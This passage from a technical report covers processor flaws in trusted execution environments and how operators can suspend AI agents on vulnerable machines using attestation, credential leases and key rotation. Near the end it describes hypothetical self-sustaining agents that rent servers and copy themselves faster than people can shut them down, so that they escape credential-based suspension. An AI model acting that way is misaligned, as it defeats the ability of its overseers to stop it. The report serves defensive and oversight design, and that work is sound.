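| The 2019 buffer attacks | 14 May 2019 | 14 May 2019 | 0 days |
| CacheOut | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 days |
| CrossTalk, a leak between processor cores | 9 June 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 83 days |
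| PLATYPUS, which infers keys from power consumption | 10 November 2020 | 10 November 2020 | 0 days |

The table understates the delay for CacheOut because it counts from the day Intel scheduled its fix. The first results on SGX had appeared on 27 January 2020, 217 days before Microsoft's update.

Microsoft's updates didn't help with attestation at the time. In Intel's older system, the processor derived its attestation keys before the operating system started, so microcode loaded later could not raise the security version number. A machine with Microsoft's fix would still fail attestation until its owner installed a new BIOS.

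The survey measured when updates became available, not when owners installed them. The researchers suspect that many machines never received them, because owners usually have to install a BIOS update by hand.

### Secret Network

Secret Network, the blockchain whose master secret the researchers extracted, shows what can happen when a vendor is slow to change the attestation status. The network was worth about $150 million in October 2022. Its master secret, a 32-byte value called the consensus seed, had not changed since launch, so extracting it exposed old transactions as well as new ones, though it did not let a thief steal ordinary funds.

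ÆPIC Leak and a related group of flaws became public on 9 August 2022. The attack code was also public, but Intel planned to keep rating unpatched machines as trusted until the following year. The announced date was March to April 2023 according to the researchers' 2023 talk, *SGX.fail*, and no later than 7 March according to their paper.

The network's community believed it was safe. The documentation required a type of server platform that the original ÆPIC Leak research had not attacked, but the network did not enforce this rule, and some server processors shared the design of vulnerable desktop chips. The researchers bought an HPE server with such a processor and registered it for less than a dollar by following the ordinary instructions.

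The SGX.Fail project's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, divides the attack into two phases. In the first, which takes no expertise, the attacker registers a vulnerable machine and receives a sealed copy of the seed. In the second, the attacker extracts the seed from their own machine, offline. Only the first phase had a deadline, so an attacker who registered in time could still extract the seed years later.

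| Date | Event | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak becomes public | 0 |
| 1 October | Researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and alert the developers | 53 |
| 4 October | The developers stop all new registrations | 56 |
| 2 November | Processor types known to be safe can register again | 85 |
| 29 November | Intel completes TCB recovery for some platforms | 112 |
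| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline for TCB recovery | 210 |

The developers acted within three days of the researchers' warning, 56 days before Intel's recovery. Most of their delay came from not realising that a publicly known flaw affected them. Intel brought its recovery date forward only after hearing from the researchers, and some popular servers and desktops still had to wait until January 2023.

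The developers estimated that 4% of the servers registered before 4 October were potentially vulnerable. The estimate leaves out attackers who obtained the seed through an existing server without registering their own on the blockchain. It includes operators with no bad intentions, who could still decide to extract the seed later.

Attestation reports contained a group number that depended on the processor type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish what the numbers meant. The developers therefore needed Intel's help to reopen registration, and Intel and the researchers worked out with them which groups to exclude. A verifier can now do this more easily, because Intel's current certificates list the version numbers directly.

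The network later moved to a new seed, and server operators deleted the old one, but earlier transactions remained at risk. More frequent attestation would not have helped, because vulnerable machines would have passed every check until Intel changed their status. A network of AI agents that shared one master key would face the same problem. Separate keys for each agent would limit what an attacker could learn from any one machine.

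### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner, who might otherwise copy the films. Intel's service correctly reported that unpatched machines were out of date, but CyberLink accepted them anyway.

Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, an attack that had been public for about four years, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code as an ordinary program and signed a false attestation report for it. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this report from a genuine one and sent the decryption keys. The researchers used the keys to play an unmodified disc in another video player, on a computer without SGX.

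CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept outdated machines. Only some PCs had SGX, and many customers would not have known how to update a BIOS. Rejecting outdated machines would have stopped these customers from watching discs they had bought. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting the machines, so the exposure had no foreseeable end. They recommended giving each small group of users a different key, so that CyberLink could revoke a leaked key without affecting everyone else.

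The two cases call for different remedies, because Secret Network needed an earlier warning from Intel, while CyberLink ignored a warning it already had. A company that runs agents in a rented data centre has fewer machines to manage than CyberLink and can demand updates from its provider, but it may be just as reluctant to stop a service that customers have paid for.

### Why operators wait

The main reason to delay enforcing a fix is to keep services available. If a verifier enforces a fix before the machine's maker has released the BIOS update, the operator cannot restore the service by updating. Even when the update is ready, the operator may have to restart thousands of servers to install it. Some fixes, such as the one for Downfall, also reduce performance.

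New microcode can cause problems of its own. In 2022, Intel postponed enforcement of an earlier group of fixes from 19 July to a date it hoped would be no later than 18 April 2023, a delay of up to nine months. It mentioned functional problems on some products and said the new date would depend on when new microcode or software became available.

Vendors can also make mistakes in the TCB list. *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post by the Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, describes one from mid-May 2025. Intel's early list required a new BIOS for a flaw that operators could fix with microcode loaded by the operating system. Intel scheduled an 8 August correction for several processors, including Ice Lake Xeons. For almost three months, a strict verifier could therefore have suspended agents on machines that already had the fix. Operators who used the default list would not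 have been affected.

Some machines will never get an update because their processors have reached the end of their servicing lifetime. According to Intel, such a machine no longer gets a positive attestation result after the first recovery that follows that date. The operator then has to replace the processor or accept a machine that fails attestation.

These customers have conflicting needs. Secret Network needed Intel to change the status immediately, while CyberLink's users needed a long time to update, if they updated at all. In their talk, the researchers criticise Intel's old attestation service for treating all customers alike. Intel now lets customers choose between an early and a standard list, which largely solves this problem, but each customer has to know that the choice exists.

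### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which agents keep running on a machine whose flaw can be exploited. Counting from public disclosure, for a machine that nobody patches, it is:

*W* = *M* + *F* + *L* + *G* + *C*

*M* is the time until the vendor releases microcode, and *F* is the further time until the machine's maker releases firmware. *L* is the further time until the vendor issues its new list, and *G* is the verifier's grace period. *C* is the wait until the next check, which can be as long as the interval between checks. If stages overlap, each term counts only the time its stage adds. An attacker who knew about the flaw before disclosure would also have the embargo period in which to exploit it.

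For Secret Network, the first four terms total 112 days, based on the published dates of 9 August 2022 and Intel's recovery on 29 November. If the network had checked its servers once a day and relied on Intel's status, the window would have been at most 112 + 1 = 113 days. With hourly checks, it would have been at most 112 + 1/24, or about 112.04 days. The table repeats the calculation for other policy delays.

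| When the new status takes effect | Policy delay, in days | Longest window with daily checks | Longest window with hourly checks | Reduction from hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of disclosure | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Intel's actual recovery in 2022 | 112 | 113 | 112.04 | 0.8% |
| Intel's original deadline | 210 | 211 | 210.04 | 0.5% |
| 12 months after disclosure | 365 | 366 | 365.04 | 0.3% |

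Checking hourly instead of daily shortens the time a vulnerable machine stays trusted by at most 23 hours in every row. This matters when the verifier enforces a fix on the day of disclosure, but it makes almost no difference when the policy is updated months later. With Intel's recovery dates, the vulnerable servers would have passed more than a hundred daily checks or thousands of hourly ones.

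*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes confidential virtual machines that repeat attestation roughly every 72 minutes. If a verifier with this interval used Intel's standard list, a machine without a new fix could pass about 7,300 checks before its status changed.

An operator who wants to shorten the window should therefore start with the policy, because requesting the early list can save up to a year. An operator can also act when a flaw is disclosed, before any status changes. In an earlier version of their paper, van Schaik and colleagues advised developers to keep their enclaves off affected machines as soon as a flaw is known. The SGX.Fail website suggests that Secret Network could do this automatically. Either approach requires someone to follow security announcements and know which processors the agents run on.

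### Whether enforcement has become faster

Intel has made prompt enforcement easier since 2022. In the three recoveries between May 2025 and February 2026, the early list was due on the day of disclosure, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. Users of Intel's older system had waited 112 days or more after ÆPIC Leak became public. Some microcode fixes also no longer require a new BIOS.

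Other fixes still require a new BIOS. In those three recoveries, Intel lists six groups of flaws that affect its fourth-generation Xeon processors. Five required only a new TDX module, but the sixth, from August 2025, required a new BIOS.

Intel now updates the standard list, its default, 12 months after a flaw is disclosed, rather than the seven months it planned for ÆPIC Leak in 2022. In Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel strongly encourages customers to make sure they understand the consequences. Verifiers that use the standard list will not enforce the fix for the TDX migration flaw, disclosed in February 2026, until 10 February 2027.

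Intel (2026) disclosed another group of high-severity flaws in the TDX module on 11 August 2026. If Intel follows its usual schedule, the standard list will not reflect them until August 2027.

AMD released its fixes for StackWarp about six months before disclosure and for Fabricked about four months before. Google said it had applied the Fabricked fix by the day of AMD's announcement. These examples are encouraging, but they cover only two flaws, and Google's statement applies only to its own servers.

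There appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 comparable to the *SGX.Fail* survey, so it is unclear whether machine makers now release firmware faster, how quickly cloud providers install it, or how many verifiers use the early list. Many organisations may not be ready to use the early list. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the 2025 IDC survey found that 84% of IT leaders consider validating attestations their main challenge in adopting confidential computing.

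## Suspending agents on vulnerable machines

When a verifier starts to reject a machine, the agents on it don't stop by themselves. The proposal assumes that people can halt them safely and replace any secrets that may have leaked. Many of the necessary parts exist, but no published design appears to cover the whole process, from a microcode flaw to restarting the agents under new keys. The procedure here therefore combines established practice with inference.

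### Key brokers and continuous attestation

A key broker stores passwords and decryption keys and releases them only to a machine that passes attestation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project, describes key brokers as a protection for AI agents, which get no keys if their machine doesn't match an approved policy. The Consortium says confidential containers, which run ordinary cloud software inside hardware-isolated virtual machines, also receive their secrets only after attestation.

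A check of this kind happens before the agent starts work, so an agent given a password in January would still have it if a researcher published a new flaw in March. The most detailed plan for repeated checks is *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, May 2026), a public draft by two companies and the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. It divides the evidence about a machine into three layers: the platform, the software loaded on it, and the behaviour of that software as it runs.

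The platform layer includes a minimum microcode version, which the draft names as its defence against Spectre and Meltdown. A machine either passes or fails this layer, and one that fails loses trust immediately. The draft recommends collecting evidence for the behaviour layer every 60 seconds by default, but it checks the other two layers mainly when a machine or program starts. To catch a newly announced microcode flaw, an operator would have to repeat the platform check as well.

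Systems that manage agents' permissions have a different gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Keeping suspension separate from deletion preserves the record of what the agent did. The paper's reasons for revoking permissions include leaked credentials, poisoned memory and abnormal activity, but not a flaw in the processor. Slides from an industry meeting, *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), describe a similar gap in commercial products. The speaker says that the new security frameworks for agents all address only trust in software, and lists Okta's identity service for agents as having no hardware attestation.

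The closest research design is *TeeDAO* (2026), in which a committee of servers runs a service inside enclaves, with each server holding a share of the service's secrets. The system reads authenticated vulnerability disclosures and revocation lists from hardware vendors, and can remove servers that run a revoked version and let them rejoin once they are patched. The rule proposed for agents is nearly the same. However, the committee's servers are interchangeable, so the others can continue when one leaves, while an agent halfway through a task usually has no substitute.

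### Credential leases

The simplest way to suspend an agent is to stop renewing its credential lease, a credential that expires after a short time unless renewed. The key broker renews the lease only after receiving a fresh attestation report.

Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last no more than two to three times the interval between checks. Suppose a machine attests every 60 seconds and its agents' credentials last 180 seconds. The machine passes at 12:00:00, and a second later the verifier adopts a new minimum version. The machine fails its next check at 12:01:00, and the verifier sends a message to the services the agents use, telling them to revoke the credentials. If that message is lost, the credentials still expire at 12:03:00.

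Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when messages revoking an agent's permissions reach only part of a system. They set up eight gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool such as a database. Two receivers each forwarded revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers then cut one receiver's link to its gateways. This receiver still confirmed and stored every revocation, so the sender's records showed success, but its four gateways were assigned 112 of the 225 requests and let them all through.

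The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second deployment. The share of requests that got through was determined by how the researchers divided requests among the gateways, so it doesn't show how often this failure occurs in practice. They also tested an agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. With the link cut, the agent made 344 successful requests after the revocation, causing 145 changes to files or databases. With the link working, the gateways refused all 31 requests it made after the revocation.

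Liu and colleagues argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the tools shows no further changes. They also point out that no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway. A lease avoids this problem because a gateway with a working clock can reject an expired credential without receiving any message.

If the key broker fails for longer than a lease lasts, every agent loses its permissions, including those on sound machines, so short leases leave agents vulnerable even to brief outages. *Resourced Authority* (2026) avoids this dependence in its design for licensing AI computation. A governing body signs a licence for a fixed period and the hardware enforces it locally, so the agent can work without contacting that body until the licence expires. Longer licences make the system more robust to outages but delay any withdrawal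 of permissions.

An operator can make some permissions last longer than others. Permission to make payments might last three minutes, and permission to search public documents a day. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking who may act on whose behalf, applies this principle by giving each piece of evidence its own maximum age, which depends partly on the risk of the transaction. The protocol checks the evidence just before someone relies on it, for example before a payment.

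### What should trigger a suspension

The microcode on a running server rarely changes, so checking it every minute finds little unless the verifier's information about which versions are vulnerable has been updated. Spina and colleagues recommend that operators be able to demand an immediate check after a security alert. The machine would pass this check too if the verifier still used the old minimum version, so the verifier's policy has to be updated first.

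Three events should lead to a suspension:

- The vendor's new TCB list marks a machine as out of date.
- The vendor or a researcher publishes a serious flaw that the list does not yet reflect. Someone then has to work out which processors and versions are affected and raise the minimum by hand.
- The machine stops sending valid reports. Spina and colleagues recommend treating two missed intervals as a failure, which means two minutes at the default setting.

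Watching an agent's behaviour cannot replace these triggers. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's actions fit its permitted job. The system might catch a hijacked agent, but a host that only reads an agent's memory doesn't change how the agent behaves.

### Why enforcement must sit outside the machine

A TEE doesn't guarantee that a program will stay available or that it will stop. The host controls the agent's network connection and decides when the agent runs, so a hostile host could block an order to halt. If the flaw also lets the host alter the agent's memory, the host could remove the code that would carry out the order.

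This is a problem for platforms that supervise agents from inside the TEE. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built one such platform, Omega, on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, alongside a supervisor with higher privileges that checks each agent's actions against a policy. This defends well against a misbehaving agent, but Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and exclude side-channel and physical attacks. A processor flaw that exposes the agents could expose the supervisor too.

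Omega also saves time by reusing platform measurements it calculated earlier. An operator using it with credential leases would need to ensure that each renewal included a new hardware report.

MITRE's draft also places the component that judges the evidence inside the TEE or next to it. Spina and colleagues have good reason to do this, because checking a running kernel can involve gigabytes of private memory. That reasoning hardly applies to a microcode version, which takes up a few bytes and reveals nothing about the customer. An outside verifier can check the signed hardware report directly, and the draft's simplest profile permits this. The draft describes the keys that sign these reports as "not extractable", but SGAxe and TEE.fail extracted such keys.

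The parties the agent depends on (the key broker, the tool gateways and the bank) should therefore enforce the suspension, because they can refuse the agent whatever its host does. The cloud provider should also shut down the virtual machine, but the protection must not depend on that shutdown.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials also works on existing servers, because it doesn't require enforcement built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through hardware and found that such enforcement was among the least mature. An agent without credentials can still compute with the data it already has, but it can do little to anyone else's systems.

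### The procedure

The table sets out a full suspension. The last column shows how well established each step is.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | The verifier raises its minimum version and lists the agents on machines below it | Possible with current vendor lists and advisories |
| 2. Stop new actions | Gateways refuse new requests from these agents | Established method of access control |
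| 3. Close open actions | Each agent finishes or undoes what it has started, within a time limit | Inference |
| 4. Save state | The agent stores its tasks and memory outside the machine | Established for ordinary failures, inference for hardware flaws |
| 5. Withdraw keys | The key broker stops renewals, services cancel credentials, and gateways confirm that they have blocked the agent | MITRE's draft and the experiments by Liu and colleagues |
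| 6. Patch or move | The operator installs the fix or prepares another machine | Established practice |
| 7. Attest | The new or patched machine passes a complete check | MITRE's draft |
| 8. Issue new secrets | Services replace the secrets that the old machine held | Established practice after a leak |
| 9. Resume | The operator compares the saved state with the records of outside services and restarts the agent | Inference |

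Steps 3 to 5 conflict because an agent needs its credentials to finish a payment, but a hostile host may be copying them at that moment. An agent with nothing left to finish should skip straight to key withdrawal. For the others, the services could replace the agent's general permission with a narrow one. Suppose an agent has paid the deposit on a hotel booking and still owes $400. The bank could permit one payment of $400 to that hotel within the next five minutes and refuse everything else. A thief who copied the new credential could not use it to pay anyone else.

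The saved state may also be wrong. CacheWarp and StackWarp let the host change what a protected machine does, so an agent's notes might record a payment approval that no customer gave. The safest starting point is a copy from before the flaw became public, which the operator can update using records from the bank and other services. Omega's tamper-evident log of each agent's actions would help with this, but any entries written after an attacker took control of the logging machine could be false from the start.

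Spina and colleagues recommend redeploying the program after a failure rather than repairing it in place. The replacement has to pass a complete check before it receives any permissions, and it doesn't inherit its predecessor's. In practice, this could mean starting a new virtual machine on the same server once the server is patched.

A suspension can also affect sound machines. Some systems use an attested machine to build or audit a program and then issue a certificate of the result. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that TCB recovery invalidates certificates issued under the old version. The operator must then repeat the build or audit on a patched machine. If the rebuilt program has a different measurement from the running one, the operator must also replace the running program everywhere. A reproducible build avoids this replacement because it gives the same measurement each time.

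### Replacing the secrets

A patch can't protect secrets that have already leaked, as Chen and colleagues pointed out for SgxPectre. The agent owner's options for dealing with a leak depend on the kind of secret.

| Secret | Remedy | What the remedy cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key for an online service | The service cancels it and issues another | Anything the thief has already read or done |
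| Key for signing messages | The owner creates a new key and tells others to reject the old one | Damage from false messages that others have already acted on |
| Key to a cryptocurrency wallet | The owner moves the funds to a new wallet | Transfers the thief has already made |
| Key for stored data | The owner encrypts the data again under a new key | Copies the thief made earlier |
| Private documents or model weights | None | The whole leak |

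Suspending an agent does not protect the money in its wallet from a thief who has copied the key. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that whoever holds a wallet's key controls the funds and that nobody can disable the wallet at the protocol level. The owner therefore has to move the money before suspending the agent, using a machine without the flaw.

Services should also cancel other old credentials at once, but issue new ones only after the new or patched machine has passed attestation. A new password sent to the vulnerable machine could leak in the same way as the old one.

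Owners can make replacement easier by giving agents fewer secrets. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend granting access only when a task needs it and withdrawing it when the task ends. The agent would then hold few credentials at any moment, leaving the owner few to cancel.

Another method is to keep the key away from the agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, an agent can request a signature but never receives the key that makes it. If the key is on a separate machine, a host that reads the agent's memory might still request false signatures, but only until the agent loses access. *InterSAGE* states that, at its highest level of protection, the key is kept in an enclave and never leaves the hardware. The attacks on SGX show that keys can leak from enclaves, so the enclave should at least be on a different type of processor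 from the agent.

Secret Network's response to ÆPIC Leak in 2022 is the closest precedent for this order. The network first shut out new servers, then readmitted safe ones, and finally replaced its master secret.

### An example with 1,000 agents

In this invented example, a company runs 1,000 agents, ten on each of 100 servers. Thirty servers have generation A processors, 40 have generation B and 30 have generation C. A researcher publishes a flaw that lets the host read protected memory on generation A, so 300 agents are at risk. The fix needs a new BIOS and a restart. Updating a server, attesting it and issuing new secrets takes an hour, and the operator can handle five servers at a time, so all 30 generation A servers are ready after six hours.

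Under immediate suspension, all 300 agents stop at once. The operator returns 50 of them to service every hour, so the first 50 lose one hour of work and the last 50 lose six. The total loss is 50 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 1,050 agent-hours. If credentials last three minutes, the agents remain exposed for at most 300 × 3/60 = 15 agent-hours after the policy changes.

With a **grace period**, each agent keeps working until the operator is ready to update its server. Each agent then loses only one hour of work, for a total of 300 agent-hours. But the second group of 50 stays exposed for one hour and the last group for five, which gives 50 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 750 agent-hours of exposure.

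**Migration.** The company suspends all 300 agents and restarts as many as it can on generations B and C. Those servers already run 700 agents and have room for 20% more, or 140. Bodea and colleagues found that a confidential virtual machine holding one agent takes about 18 seconds to start. If the company starts 20 at a time, all 140 are running after seven rounds, or just over two minutes. The other 160 agents are on 16 servers, which the operator updates first. These agents lose 50 × (1 + 2 + 3) + 10 × 4 = 340 agent-hours, and the moved agents lose about three in total.

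| Response | Work lost, in agent-hours | Exposure, in agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | 1,050 | At most 15 |
| Grace period | 300 | 750 |
| Migration | About 343 | At most 15 |

Migration is the best choice here. It loses little more work than the grace period and exposes the agents for no longer than immediate suspension does. Its advantage grows if the fix is late. In the *SGX.Fail* survey, the median manufacturer took 52 days after disclosure to release a BIOS update. Each day of waiting would mean 300 × 24 = 7,200 agent-hours of lost work under immediate suspension, or the same amount of added exposure under a grace period. Migration would leave 160 agents idle until the company rented more servers.

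To move an agent off a vulnerable machine, the company should start a new virtual machine with new secrets instead of using live migration. Live migration copies the agent's memory, including any leaked password and anything the attacker has changed. It was also the source of the most serious TDX flaw that Google's engineers found.

Migration also requires safe machines to move the agents to. StackWarp affected every AMD generation from Zen 3 to Zen 5 that supports SEV-SNP. If A, B and C were those three generations, all 1,000 agents would be at risk and none of the spare capacity would be safe to use. A company that depends on its agents should therefore have access to machines from a second vendor.

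If the agents can't be migrated, the length of any grace period should depend on what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. If a host can do this with software alone, and the method is public, the agents should stop immediately. A grace period of a few hours may be acceptable if the attack requires an unusual setting or weeks of preparation.

MITRE's draft has no grace period for a platform that fails. An operator who followed it could create one only by waiting to raise the minimum version, and until then the vulnerable machine would appear as a normal pass. Adding a separate status with an end date would be more honest. The draft already has an intermediate status, "alert", for unusual behaviour.

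### Mass outages and false alarms

A rule that suspends agents on a popular processor could stop a great many at once. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion. If many companies applied the same automatic rule to the same list, a new entry might have a similar effect.

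A suspension should be easier to reverse than a crash, because the operator has saved the agents' state and can restore their permissions remotely. Companies could also suspend agents in stages, starting with those that hold the most valuable secrets, and require a person's approval before stopping more than a certain share. Spina and colleagues recommend involving people in the recovery of large fleets, depending on how severe the failure is. Staged suspension and human approval both leave some agents exposed for longer. A hospital or power company would need a way to work without its agents anyway, because the cloud provider's servers can also fail for ordinary reasons.

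Some designs for safer agents would make outages worse. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes agents on the NEAR blockchain that need approval from several independent TEEs for each transaction. If one TEE is compromised, the others withhold approval. But because all of them must approve, suspending one machine would also block the agent. Requiring only two approvals out of three would let it continue.

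A competitor or criminal might also try to cause a suspension, for example by spreading a false report of a flaw. TeeDAO accepts only authenticated disclosures from vendors or trusted channels, which prevents forgery but relies on the vendor's judgment. Intel's faulty list of May 2025 shows that even a genuine list can cause a false alarm. A sensible rule would let outside researchers trigger a short suspension that would end automatically unless the vendor or a second expert confirmed the flaw.

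Someone could also trigger a suspension by blocking a machine's reports, since silence counts as failure. The machine's host gains nothing from this, because it could switch the agent off anyway, but an attacker on the network could stop the agents on a sound machine with two minutes of interference. Sending reports over two separate connections would make this harder. Spina and colleagues also propose recording results in a public log that nobody can alter afterwards, so that a false or missing result would leave evidence.

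### Interrupted work and surviving copies

Programmers have standard ways to handle an agent failing in the middle of a task. For example, they can give each payment a unique number so that the bank ignores a second request with the same number. A restarted agent can then repeat its last step without paying twice. Suspension adds little risk to tasks designed this way. If an agent controls machinery, however, losing its permissions at the wrong moment could be dangerous, so another system has to be ready to take over before the agent is suspended.

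Suspension is harder when agents delegate part of a task to other agents, as they often do, because those agents may run on different machines. In InterSAGE, cancelling an agent's credential also cancels those of every agent that received authority from it. If an agent on a vulnerable server has delegated work to five agents on sound servers, suspending it would stop all six. This is the safe choice if the first agent may have given false instructions, but it extends the outage beyond the vulnerable machines. Forough and colleagues list attestation across chains of agents as an open research problem.

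A copy of an agent might also survive the suspension. If the host has read the agent's entire memory, it may be able to run the agent elsewhere, outside any TEE. The copy cannot use the owner's accounts without valid credentials, which is another reason to cancel the old credentials as well as switching off the original machine.

Some agents might copy themselves. Qu and colleagues distinguish several levels of independence. An agent at the first level depends on a person for its accounts and computing power, and that person can easily stop it by ending the program or revoking its credentials. An agent at the third level earns its own money, rents servers and starts new copies. It survives if it creates copies faster than others can shut them down. For example, if it starts six copies a day and others shut down five a day, there will be 30 more copies after a month.

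Suspension based on credentials would not stop such an agent, because it pays for its servers from its own wallet. Qu and colleagues consider these agents a near-term possibility but found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. The proposal covers agents that companies run on known machines and supply with credentials, and these belong to the first level.

### Who decides

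Whoever sets the minimum version decides which agents have to stop. In MITRE's draft, the chip vendor and the cloud provider define the acceptable versions of microcode and firmware. Both have the necessary knowledge, but both have reasons to be lenient. A vendor may not want to declare its own products unsafe, and a provider loses income when its servers stand idle. A TEE is also supposed to protect the customer from the provider.

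A regulator could decide instead. *AGAPECert* (2022), a system for certifying private data, includes the processor's security version number in each certificate, so a regulator can judge the certificate against the flaws known at the time. *Resourced Authority* points out that in a licensing system, power lies with whoever holds the key that signs the licences. It suggests that the key be held by a regulator, by a group of representatives who must agree, or in escrow. Any of these could stop the agents of many companies at once, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to abuse that power.

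Suspension doesn't need a central authority, because each party can decide what it will accept. The agent's owner can set a minimum version in the key broker, and a bank can set a stricter one for payments above a certain amount. The bank can still refuse the agent if the owner is careless, and an agent refused by an overly strict bank loses access to one account but can continue its other work. The vendor's list serves as advice to each party, and the owner, who will have to replace the secrets if they leak, decides whether to halt the agent altogether.

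## Protection against flaws not yet known

The vendor's list and the policies of banks and owners cover only flaws that someone has found and published. Until a flaw is published, a machine that has it passes attestation and its agents keep running, however strict the policy. New flaws are common. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Many were bugs in AMD's graphics products, but some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

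### Why speculation keeps leaking

*Spectre is here to stay*, a paper by engineers at Google, argues that these leaks come from the way fast processors work, not from mistakes in particular chips. A program can directly access only its registers and memory, but the processor also has hidden state, such as the contents of its caches and predictors. This state doesn't affect the program's results, but it does affect its speed, because caches and predictors exist to make programs run faster. Anyone who can time a program can therefore learn something about the hidden state and the code that changed it.

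Making the clock less precise doesn't prevent an attacker from telling which cache a read came from. Reading from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and reading from the next one 12. That 9-cycle difference is 3 nanoseconds on a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles per second. Many programming languages offer a clock that counts in steps of 1,000 nanoseconds, but an attacker who repeats the operation 334 times accumulates a difference of 1,002 nanoseconds, which the clock can show.

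The engineers also tried to repair the problem in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Putting a barrier at every branch made a standard benchmark 2.8 times slower. Lighter repairs slowed code by 10% to 19% but stopped only some attacks. A colleague also accidentally removed some of the protection while optimising the code. The engineers found no workable software repair for variant 4, in which the processor reads from memory before an earlier write to the same place has taken effect. Chrome's developers decided to run different websites in separate processes instead.

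The engineers studied only attacks within a single process, so they haven't shown that every TEE leaks. Their work matters for agents that run other people's code, such as a downloaded tool. If the tool runs in the same process that holds the agent's passwords, no reliable barrier separates them, even inside a sound enclave. The Hacker News describes a test on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code from multiple customers, in which researchers used one program to steal an access token from another. Cloudflare has since strengthened the separation and says it found no sign of real attacks.

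*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) finds that chip designers have learned since 2018 to prevent flaws like Meltdown with a reasonably small loss of speed. Flaws like Spectre have been much harder to prevent, because an attack can potentially use any predictor to start and any hidden state to leak the secret. Randal concludes that the usual defences protect against only a small subset of the variants.

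Later attacks support this conclusion. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns targeting JIT engines* reports that Branch Target Reuse, disclosed in September 2026, could leak about 5.7 kilobytes per second on a recent Intel core. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, responded by focusing on isolating websites from one another, as Chrome's developers had done years earlier. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* reported three more side channels, which affect AMD's Zen 5 servers.

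AMD classed a side channel in the scheduler of its Zen processors as a variant of known techniques and referred programmers to its existing advice, as Intel did with Interrupt Injection. This response gives verifiers no new version to require.

### The embargo as a blind spot

Researchers discovered Spectre in 2017 but kept it under embargo until January 2018. An embargo protects customers as long as nobody else finds the flaw, but it keeps verifiers from learning which machines are vulnerable.

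The ÆPIC Leak embargo covered 247 of the 359 days between the researchers' report and Intel's first TCB recovery. Even a verifier that rejected vulnerable machines from the day of disclosure would have accepted them for 69% of that time.

The danger is smaller if the vendor releases the fix early, as AMD did about four months before Fabricked was disclosed. Operators who install every update promptly are then protected before they know what the flaw is. A verifier could encourage prompt updates by requiring the newest released version, rather than accepting any version without a known flaw. This is possible with AMD's reports but harder on Intel servers, because Intel commonly issues the new certificates only at disclosure.

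### Whether automated discovery helps

Finding a processor flaw by chance is difficult. With 1,000 instructions, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences of five. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years, and real processors have thousands of instructions.

Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, narrowed the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their program builds a sequence of instructions, runs it on a real processor and receives measurements of what happened inside. It learns to favour sequences more likely to reveal a leak. It found previously unknown leaks on two Intel designs, Skylake-X and Raptor Lake. Some arose when the processor switched between two older groups of arithmetic instructions.

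Tol and colleagues assumed that the processor had the latest microcode, so a version check would have accepted such a machine. To turn a leaking sequence into a complete attack, however, the attacker still has to find a valuable secret that the sequence can reach.

Language models can now do some of the preparatory work for finding new flaws. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that designs experiments, writes test programs and works out properties of a processor that matter for Spectre, such as the size of its predictors. The agents tried 16 tasks five times each on one commercial chip. They answered correctly in 65 of the 80 attempts and solved 15 of the tasks at least once. The chip used RISC-V, an open instruction set, and the agents were describing its design rather than looking for new flaws. The system also needed an added check on the evidence,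 because the agents sometimes drew conclusions without the necessary controls.

Another system, *uGen* (2026), generates demonstration attacks and adapts them. Tools like these could shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and a working attack on a particular processor. This would make it riskier for a verifier to wait months before updating its policy.

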